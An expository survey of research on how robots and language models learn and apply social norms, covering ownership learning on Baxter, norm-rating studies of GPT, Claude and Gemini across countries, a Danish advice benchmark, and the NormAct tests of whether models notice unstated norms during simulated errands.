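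Dempster's rule already satisfies the first three requirements. For the fourth, the modified theory records which statements have gone into each result. For the fifth, it leaves some doubt, 0.1 by default, about any statement that would otherwise be certain. The sixth holds because the robot accepts a status only if the center of its interval is at least 0.9, and Olson and Forbus prove that any threshold above 0.5 is enough. The modified theory still gives no answer when two bodies of evidence overlap only in part. The 2017 algorithm with fixed weights fails the second requirement because later answers count more, and the fourth because hearing the same answer again moves the interval.

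However, the theory also has a weakness, because it can hide a large minority. If 60 people say that muting is unnecessary and 40 say that it is obligatory, each with a reliability of 0.5, the support for the majority's view exceeds 0.999. With equal weights for all answers, the 2017 algorithm would end near 0.6, which is the useful number for a robot that needs to know how many people share a norm.

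Estimating reliability is also hard. Olson and Forbus propose that a hearer ask how often it would be truthful in the speaker's position, but they concede that a new artificial agent has no such experience. They also note that one person could flood the system with testimony. The theory recovers what a population believes, whether right or wrong, and they advise against letting it guide a machine's actions without separate moral safeguards. They support the theory with proofs but did not test it on a robot.

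### Learning whose things are whose

All these methods estimate norms one at a time, for actions that somebody has already listed. A robot that clears tables needs more general norms, because it can't ask about every cup. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that infers general prohibitions from particular cases.

They point out that a short rebuke can teach a robot several things. If a cleaning robot picks up a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should leave this mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system stores these separately, as a probability of ownership, a permission or prohibition for one object, and a rule. One such rule, written "forbid trash if ownedBy any," prohibits throwing away anything that somebody owns.

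When a person prohibits an action on an object and no existing rule covers the case, the system starts with a rule that has no conditions, then adds conditions until the rule covers few objects on which people have allowed the action. When a person allows an action that a rule prohibits, the system narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly, in which case the system assumes that they may have left out details but did not mean something broader than they said. For example, "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it," but hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff."

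A robot can also infer ownership from rules, and rules from ownership. Suppose its only rule is against throwing away owned things, and it gives a probability of 0.3 that a cup belongs to the only person who could own it. If someone tells it not to throw the cup away, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 1, since ownership is the only reason it has for the prohibition. But the rule might be incomplete, and dirty cups might be off limits too. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose between these explanations. If the current rules conflict with more than 10% of what people have said, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimates of who owns what.

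The simulated test used 20 colored blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and the other five blocks had no owner. The system had to learn three rules: don't throw away anything that someone owns, don't pick up the second agent's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. The table shows the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

| | All blocks | Half of the blocks | A quarter of the blocks |
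|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Ownership uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A system that allowed everything would score 58.3%, so permissions for just five blocks helped noticeably. But with so few examples, the system often found rules that differed considerably from the real ones and fitted the examples by coincidence. For example, a rule about blocks in one corner might fit if the second agent's blocks happened to lie there. A person can read the rules, spot such a mistake and state the right rule. Tan and colleagues expected these corrections to improve performance, but did not include them in their experiment.

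In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and received a correction after each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks, so a person supervising the robot would have to step in at nearly every third block. A system that allowed everything averaged 15 mistakes. When the task was to collect the blocks, the first system again averaged 6.3, but the system that allowed everything averaged only 8.75.

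The team also filmed the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one rebuke, "No Baxter, that's mine!", it learned a norm about ownership and left the speaker's other red objects alone while clearing the rest of the table. When a second person told it to throw away one of the first person's things, it refused and apologized. The second person then falsely claimed to be the sole owner, and Baxter, which had no safeguard against such lies, threw the object away.

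### How people prefer to teach

A learning method also has to suit the people who do the teaching. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, the 2020 paper by Malle and colleagues, describes a method that starts with research on the community to build an initial norm base. Community members then correct the norm base in a "Norm Learning Game". For example, a teacher tells a simulated nursing robot that it is at the front desk and has to take medication to Ms. Jones. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can correct its idea of the context, add a missing norm, or tell it that one norm matters more than another. The first version would use only text and a limited set of actions, with virtual reality to follow.

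One reason to play a game first is that prohibitions are hard to teach in other ways. In the photograph experiments, people were slow to recognize them. In one of the paper's two studies, 80 people listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per pictured scene. A robot also can't learn many prohibitions by watching a well-behaved community, because people there rarely break them. In a simulation, the robot can propose something outrageous and be corrected without harming a patient. The argument is sound, but the two studies only collected norms from people and didn't test teaching them to a robot.

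Later research observed people while they taught. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people could teach a simulated healthcare robot either by instructing it or by evaluating the actions it proposed. Of these teachers, 89.5% used both methods, switching between them depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that people's growing trust in the robot also affects their choice.

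*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) notes that existing systems usually accept only one type of feedback or treat variation in it as noise. Such a system would miss a teacher's change from instructing to praising, which may indicate that the robot has improved.

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues built a learner that accepts both demonstrations and evaluations of its behavior. A simulated agent had to cross a grid of 50 cells to reach a goal without entering cells of prohibited colors, and a program acted as the teacher. More demonstration tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach the goal. A mix of 70% demonstration and 30% evaluation was the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. The agent practiced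 for up to 100 episodes to learn the values of five colors, which would exhaust most human teachers. A follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), sped up learning by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one.

Both learners store norms as rewards, so Malle, Bello and Scheutz's 2019 objection applies to them. A low value for a red cell doesn't show whether entering it breaks a norm or is merely a detour.

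Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, found that interactive teaching can build the teacher's trust in a robot even when it learns imperfectly. That trust should keep people willing to teach, but it could also lead them to stop correcting the robot before it has learned the norm.

### How few is few?

"Few examples" means something different in nearly every study.

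| Study | Teaching | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues | 30 people's answers about six actions in each context | Algorithm run on survey data |
| *What am I allowed to do here?* | Up to three answers per location | Physical robot that did not act on the norms |
| Tan and colleagues | Permissions for 5 to 20 blocks; one rebuke on film | Simulation, then a physical robot on film |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Feedback over up to 100 episodes | Simulated agent with simulated teachers |

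The robots that needed the fewest examples relied on the most preparation by their designers. Pepper needed one answer per norm because its designers had supplied the six actions and an image recognition network already trained on a large collection of photographs of places. Baxter needed one rebuke because its designers had given it the concepts of ownership, color and location. In both cases the teacher only had to select among possibilities that an engineer had written down. That may be good enough for a small and stable workplace, but it will not work for a norm that depends on something the designers left out, such as whether a patient's relatives have just had bad news.

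A single answer is also enough only if it is correct. One librarian can tell a robot what the rule is, but not how many readers follow it or demand that others do. To learn that, the robot needs a sample of the community, and 30 people is more realistic than three.

None of these systems was used on a deployed robot. Pepper collected norms, with an experimenter giving all the answers, but acting on those norms was left to future work. Baxter acted on what it had learned, but only in three staged scenes with members of the research team.

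## What language models learn about norms from text

A robot that asks thirty people about the norms of a library gets a small but direct sample of the community. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, hardly any of whom meant to teach it a norm. Their sentences aren't labeled with a context, a deontic type or a reliability weight. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next words, so it will pick up a norm about libraries only if the norm improves its predictions.

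### How prediction can teach a norm

Suppose someone writes on a forum, "My neighbor runs his blender at 5 am. Am I wrong to be furious?" The post describes a behavior and one person's reaction to it, and the replies show whether others share that reaction. A model needs something that works like a norm about noise and time of day to predict that most replies will be sympathetic, and that fewer would be if the blender ran at noon.

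Different kinds of writing give different information about a norm. A travel guide's remark that people stand on the right of an escalator is evidence that the practice is common, and a complaint about someone who stood on the left is evidence that people demand it of others. Advice columns tend to add a reason for the norm. Stories show how people behave and how others react, often without stating a rule.

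Even a few words can imply several norms. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from the Dear Abby advice column, a set of short everyday stories, and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where users ask whether they behaved badly. Paid workers then wrote down 292,000 rules of thumb that these situations brought to mind. "Punching a friend who stole from me" led to four: it is unacceptable to injure someone, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. Because the workers already knew these norms, the dataset shows what a sentence conveys to an informed reader, which is more than a program could get from the sentence alone. A language model has to learn the rest from other texts, such as the many that describe how people react when someone punches another person.

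Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people, like language models, act by completing patterns. A person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. The theory associates implicit norms with long-term memory, which would correspond to a language model's weights, and explicit norms with adaptation to the present context, which would correspond to the prompt. Because this theory of human behavior is modeled on language models, it can't serve as evidence that the models learn norms well.

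A simpler idea is that a model aggregates opinions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* makes the working assumption that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training data. If that is roughly right, the model's "community" is made up of people weighted by how much they write. Someone who has posted a thousand comments about library manners would influence the model far more than a librarian who has posted none.

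### What people leave out

The phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe," an example that *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) takes from earlier research. Researchers call this reporting bias, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines as a mismatch between how often something appears in writing and how common it really is, which arises because people rarely report obvious events.

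The same bias should affect text about norms. Thousands of readers sit quietly in a library without anyone writing about it, while one person who shouts into a phone may prompt a long online thread. A model trained on such threads could overestimate how often people shout in libraries. It should still learn that people disapprove of it, because the threads are full of complaints. Text is therefore probably better evidence of how strongly people demand a behavior than of how many people do it.

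The hardest norms for a language model to absorb would be those that people neither break nor discuss. For example, hardly anyone has written that a visitor shouldn't sit on an occupied chair. A model can probably infer that norm from what it has absorbed about chairs and strangers, but models seem to be weak on small physical norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), which Scheutz co-wrote, found that even strong models struggle with the implicit norms of everyday tasks such as cleaning and tidying.

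### Early datasets and Delphi

One early remedy was to pay people to write down obvious norms. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that judged everyday actions. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training set held 1.7 million judgments compiled from Social Chemistry and other existing datasets. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also easily got it to give racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Its developers described it as a model of people's moral judgments, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that any system that issues moral judgments also creates and reinforces norms.

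Delphi's answers also tended to reflect the most typical context. For instance, it rated yelling as inappropriate, although yelling is fine for guests on a roller coaster. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, therefore started from a behavior and asked workers for situations in which it would be expected, okay or unexpected. This produced 155,000 norms tied to settings, roles and other conditions, though independent raters judged only about half of those they checked to be fully correct. The Delphi team published a journal version of its work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. By then research had largely shifted to general-purpose models, which researchers were testing with the old datasets.

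### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, reading and fiddling with one's phone, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a church and a bus, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people (the same number by coincidence), all in the United States, each rated 50 of the scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

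In May 2025 the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. The estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages (an R² of 0.89). They were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 participants' own ratings came as close to the group's average. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the team also tried rounding the model's estimates, which were still closer than the ratings of 553 of the 555 participants.

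In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Average error | Average error, rounded | People outperformed | People outperformed, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², 0.91, but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because R² measures how well a model's estimates match the differences between scenarios, and it can be high even if the estimates are all somewhat too high or too spread out. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², 0.82, and its estimates clustered at a few values such as 6.75 and 7.85.

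A model can have a small average error and still be far off on some scenarios. The next table shows five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong. The later models' estimates are derived from the errors that Strimling and colleagues report.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
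| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

GPT-4.5 made its largest error when rating the scenario of waving to a friend in one's own room. Perhaps it interpreted the phrase as someone waving while alone. The other three models rated the scenario close to 8 or above, so text evidently contains enough information to rate it correctly.

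Three of the four models rated the appropriateness of reading in church too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these models treated it as private reading during a service, while people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, the models may have had the right norm for the wrong activity. All four models rated kissing in a cinema too high and mumbling in one too low. Films and novels may often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely show the people sitting behind them. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a cinema it is about the most considerate way to talk. The team offers these explanations as speculation and did not test them.

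For a robot, individual errors matter more than the average. For example, a robot classroom assistant that relied on Claude Sonnet 4's estimate would discourage pupils from reading.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The models estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own views. Suppose half of a group rates an action 5 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 has no error and every person is off by one point, even though each of them may know what the others think.

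Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their impression of a shared standard, not merely a preference. They have a point, since someone who likes to sing on buses may still rate it as inappropriate. But personal taste very likely plays some part in the ratings, and we can't tell from their reply how large that part is.

It is better to give people the models' task, as the same group did in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). In that study, 320 people estimated the average American rating for the same scenarios, and the six models tested clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behavior as simply right or wrong even though the question was about a population average. The models' advantage is therefore not just a product of the mismatched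 tasks. However, the follow-up supports only the claim that the models do better than the average person, which is more modest than the first study's headline claim that they do better than everyone.

### Disagreement, confidence and wording

An average rating of 5 could mean that everybody is lukewarm about a behavior or that half the population objects to it. A robot needs to know which, because prevalence is part of what makes something a norm. Asking a model the same question many times doesn't help much, because its answers vary far less than people's do. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings, or the share of people who would choose each option. They compared the estimates with 727 Americans' ratings of 144 moral scenarios and with a survey on family values from 32 countries.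 Asking for these estimates captured the range of human opinion better than repeating the original question.

The models could also predict fairly well how much people would disagree, but they estimated their own errors badly. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it has misjudged a behavior such as reading in class.

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of a question matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research by slightly rewording them. The match between models' and people's ratings fell significantly, though the size of the drop varied by model. They conclude that models are likely to respond differently from people to anything new. Dillion and colleagues object that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one in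 which a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten." In their own tests, models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear.

The objection weakens the original experiment but doesn't remove the worry. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with various rules of thumb from Social Chemistry. The answers had five levels, so a model could be at most four levels off. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.8 levels off with a plain prompt and about 2.5 when the prompt also described the answer options. These models date from 2024, and larger and newer ones tend to be steadier, but a designer would do well to ask any important question in several ways.

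### Why a second model adds less than a second person

If one model makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and average the answers. This works only as far as their errors differ. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size σ, and ρ is the average correlation between them. Then

variance of the pooled error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding more estimates shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. In the 2025 study, the correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. A small part of this correlation comes from noise in the human averages, which affects every model's error alike. With these figures, pooling four models cuts the typical error by about 21%, and pooling any number of similar models would cut it by at most 30%. Pooling four people whose errors were unrelated would cut their typical error by half,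 and pooling twenty-five would cut it by 80%.

The follow-up found this pattern in practice. Errors were similar across runs of the same model and even across different models, so pooling models improved their estimates very little. Individual people did much worse than individual models, but their errors differed, so pooling their estimates helped greatly. Even their habit of giving extreme answers does less harm when the answers are averaged. If six people out of ten guess 9 and four guess 0, each is far from a true average of 5.5, but their mean guess is 5.4.

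Groups of people and models together did substantially better than either alone. This makes sense if the people's errors are mostly unrelated to the models' errors. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 29%. For example, three of the models gave estimates that were too low for reading in church, and a few people who had been to a service could have raised the combined estimate.

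*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) provides similar evidence from a study of how models and people respond to news headlines that tend to elicit ethnic and gender bias. Simple averaging over several models could make the bias worse. As groups grew, groups of models soon stopped improving while groups of people kept improving, and mixed groups eventually outperformed both. Weighting each member by how well it did in a given context worked better for the models than simple averaging.

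None of this would help with errors that people and models share. If Americans in general misjudge what other Americans think, a larger crowd will misjudge it too.

### Other countries

The tests with the 555 scenarios covered only American norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared norms across countries. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

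All four models made societies look too similar, estimating differences that were on average between 43% and 49% as large as the survey's. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. For each scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33.

Both studies tested GPT-5. Its R² of 0.91 on the American scenarios amounts to a correlation of about 0.95, while its correlation across societies was 0.27. The American figure reflects whether the model can tell that shouting is worse in church than at a football game. The cross-society figure reflects whether it can tell in which countries people mind the shouting more. A robot maker who saw only the American figure could badly overestimate how well the robot would do abroad.

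The models identified cultural differences much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. In general, they did better on behaviors that disapproving people were likely to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss differences over such behaviors more explicitly, which would be another case of reporting bias. Guidebooks, for example, warn tourists about kissing in public but rarely mention reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues regard this explanation as provisional because they studied only 15 behaviors.

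Models understated the differences between societies, and asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. But larger differences weren't always more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

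When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. Americans' actual ratings matched less well, ranking between 4th and 24th out of 90. So the models default to their own estimate of American norms, which isn't especially close to what Americans in the survey said.

The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not representative. In the average society, 70% of respondents were students. However, the students' averages were almost the same as everyone's, and asking GPT-5 about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The study also can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

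A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that language models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other nations (summarized in Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

No single label describes a country's norms, because people within one culture also disagree. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found such disagreement in *Whose Norms?*, although the country and the scenario shifted judgments more than the age or gender of the people involved. Within the United States, Galarnyk and colleagues report that models came closest to younger people with higher incomes. All 11 models were closest to people under 40, but the income pattern is less clear, with eight models closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three closest to those earning under $30,000.

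### What Danes would advise

Rating scales are easy to score, but people usually ask a chatbot what to do. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question in Danish in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*. To show why norms need context, they note that Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport, but that it is fine when the train is late.

The researchers took their material from *Sara og Monopolet*, a radio program that has run since 2003. Listeners send in dilemmas, and a panel, usually of three guests, discusses what they should do. In one dilemma, a woman's partner keeps seeing his ex-girlfriend and tells her only when she asks. The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes and gave each to several models as an ordinary request for advice. Because the program exists mainly as audio, the panel's answers were unlikely to be in the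 models' training data.

Other language models then split each answer into separate recommendations, noted whether the answer was for or against each one, and matched them with the panel's. The final score is the average of two measures. The first is the number of recommendations on which the tested model and the panel agree, divided by the total number of recommendations the two made. The second covers only recommendations that both mentioned, and is the share on which they took the same side.

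| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

Even perfect agreement would score below 1. If a model and the panel gave the same eight recommendations, the first measure would be 8/16, or 0.5, because the total counts both lists, and the average would be 0.75. A score of 0.568 is therefore closer to perfect agreement than it looks, though still well short of it.

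Surprisingly, a small model came first and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last. Length may explain part of this. Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer advice, while larger models tended to write long, detailed lists, and every recommendation that the panel didn't make lowers a model's score on the first measure. The ranking may therefore reflect whether a model answers as briefly as a radio guest more than how well it understands Danish norms. Gemma also did the matching, which might have favored its own answers.

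The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members are often celebrities, speaking on air about dilemmas that editors picked partly for entertainment, and Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that such guests may avoid controversial opinions. The panel also gives advice, which isn't quite the same as stating a norm. Two Danes could agree on what neighbors owe each other and still disagree about whether to write a note or ring the bell. All the models agreed with the panel more on neighbors, shared housing and disturbed sleep than on most other topics, perhaps because people everywhere complain about these in much the same way.

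### Norms that developers write

Post-training lets a developer add to the norms a model has absorbed and change their relative strength. Developers increasingly base this training on a published document.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI made a similar change to its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the earlier detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

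A robot with an explicit norm system looks up a stored norm when it acts. Neither document gives a language model such a system. Developers use a document in training either as more text for the model to learn from or as a standard for rewarding its answers. This turns the document's explicit norms into implicit ones, in the terms of Leibo and colleagues.

The documents also differ from norms in Malle's sense, because one company wrote them and no community has to follow them or demand that others do. Some of their content, such as honesty, is already a widely shared norm. Other parts, such as how a model should treat human oversight, concern situations that no human community has much experience with, so pretraining text offers less to build on.

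It is difficult to find out what a model learned from a particular document, because it may have learned the same norm from others. Suppose a developer adds the sentence "Don't reveal a surprise party to the guest of honor" to the training data. A model that keeps the secret may have learned to do so from that sentence, but it could just as well have learned from the many stories about surprise parties. To tell which, the developer would have to test the model before and after training on the new sentence. The tests should include cases where the reason for the norm no longer holds, such as when the guest has already found out and wants to help with the food. Asking the model to repeat the sentence isn't enough, because it might do so perfectly and still mention the party when the guest asks what everyone is doing on Saturday.

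## Noticing that a norm applies

A model that can predict how appropriate Americans consider reading in church may still fail to apply that norm during a task if the instructions don't mention it. Proactive compliance means following a relevant norm without being told to, and a robot would need to do this all day. Someone who sends a robot to collect a parcel won't think to tell it to stand in line.

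Asking a machine about a norm reveals the norm, so to test whether the machine notices norms on its own, researchers have to give it a task that doesn't appear to be about norms and watch how it carries out the task.

### Norms hidden in errands

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated scenes for this purpose, 50 for each of eleven kinds of errand. In each scene, a language model controls a character in a 3D world and receives an ordinary errand, such as collecting a toy bear from a pickup point where several people are already in line. The model can get the bear by joining the line or by walking straight to the counter, and the instruction doesn't mention the line. Every scene has a reference plan that reaches the goal and obeys the norm, so the model never has to give up one for the other.

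The model receives a picture from the character's point of view, a copy in which each usable object is numbered, and a list of 18 possible actions, such as walking to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone or waiting. In each of up to three rounds, the model writes a sequence of actions, the simulator carries them out, and the model gets a new picture. Evaluation programs then check separately whether the actions reached the goal and whether they complied with the norm, so a model that cuts the line gets no credit for compliance even if it writes about being polite.

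Zhao and colleagues gave the model three levels of hint. At the lowest level it got only the errand. At the next it also got a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." At the highest it got the norm itself, such as to use the crosswalk.

Without a hint, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in about 67% of their combined trials but complied with the norm in only about 25%. The most common outcome, in 751 of 1,650 trials, was that the model did the errand but broke the norm. The table shows the percentages for each errand.

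| Hidden norm | Complied, no hint | Complied, general reminder | Complied, norm stated | Goal and norm, no hint | Goal and norm, norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 59.3 |
| Give way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 38.0 | 97.0 |
| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
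| Walk up to someone before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| Turn off a running faucet | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 38.7 |
| Wait in line | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 9.3 | 32.0 |
| Let an elderly person sit first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 49.3 |
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| Put a shared mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Wash a used dish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
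| Average | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 | 20.2 | 50.6 |

The last row averages the rows above. The paper's main text gives slightly different compliance totals (26.4%, 43.5% and 63.9%), but the pattern is the same.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the social knowledge but fail to activate it. The models' scores when told the norm are weak evidence for this, since a model can obey a rule it has just been given. General reminders are better evidence, because "Please follow traffic rules" doesn't state the rule about crosswalks, and a model that improves after such a reminder must already have had the specific norm. Compliance rose by about 19 percentage points on average, and from 38% to 90% for giving way. The reminder made no difference for washing dishes, so the results don't show whether the models had that norm.

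The zeros for the mop and the dish probably exaggerate the failure. Both norms apply only after the errand is done, and the trial ends as soon as the model decides it has finished. A person who has just mopped a floor might also pause before putting the mop away. But the timing can't explain why the models almost always went into the bedroom or so rarely waited in line, because those norms apply while the errand is still under way.

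### When stating the norm isn't enough

Even when the instruction stated the norm, the models complied in fewer than two thirds of trials. Telling them to use the crosswalk raised compliance only from 37.3% to 38.7%. Since the models had been told the norm, the trouble must lie in finding the crosswalk in the picture or in planning a route across it.

In the errand about asking for directions, two people are talking and a third is free, so the right plan is to ask the third. Stating the norm not to interrupt raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that met both standards fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. It seems that models often avoided interrupting by asking nobody.

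Zhao and colleagues had a smaller model label each planning failure. Failures in which the planner ignored the norm fell from 757 without a hint to 204 with the norm stated. Those in which it recognized the norm but chose the wrong action, object or order fell only from 160 to 126. Those in which it gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 111 to 380. Stating a norm removes the need to notice it, but the planner still has to fit it into a plan that achieves the goal. A human reviewer agreed with 97 of 120 sampled labels, which is good enough for the broad trend.

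This may be why the benefit of stating a norm varies so much between tests. In the *NormGym* experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol seldom failed once told the norm. The NormAct planners are older and also had to find the relevant people and objects in a picture.

### Describing the scene and looking up norms

Zhao and colleagues tried three further kinds of hint with Gemini 3 Pro, which had done best overall. The results are again in percent.

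| Added to the errand | Complied | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 77.3 | 24.2 |
| General reminder | 49.3 | 78.4 | 41.6 |
| Statement of the norm | 70.7 | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| Description of relevant details | 67.1 | 67.5 | 50.2 |
| Norms retrieved from a database | 24.5 | 83.6 | 23.1 |
| Hint written by a second model | 50.0 | 76.2 | 46.7 |

The descriptions do not state the norm. For the pickup errand, the added sentence says that several people are standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. This sentence helped Gemini nearly as much as stating the norm did.

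The retrieved norms came from more than 150,000 entries in NormBank, the dataset that ties behaviors to settings and roles. For each scene, a program searched these entries using the instruction, the visible objects and the location, then placed the five best matches before the text of the errand. Compliance was slightly lower with these norms than with no hint.

Zhao and colleagues take the difference to show that the model has general knowledge of norms but fails to get from the scene to the right norm. This is plausible, but the descriptions also make the task easier, because a person who knew the hidden norm wrote them and chose the one or two details that mattered from a picture full of objects. Choosing those details is most of what noticing a norm requires. Some descriptions give even more help. The one for the bedroom errand includes an instruction to consider whether to go in even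 though the door is open, which is close to stating the norm.

The retrieved norms had no such help, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how many of them fitted the scene. If the search returned five entries about behavior in yards when the problem was a line of people, the result only shows that irrelevant norms don't help. Reminders such as "Please follow traffic rules" are just as general as the database entries, but they nearly doubled Gemini's compliance, presumably because a person had picked one that suited the errand. So the experiment shows only that written norms didn't help the planner when a text search chose them.

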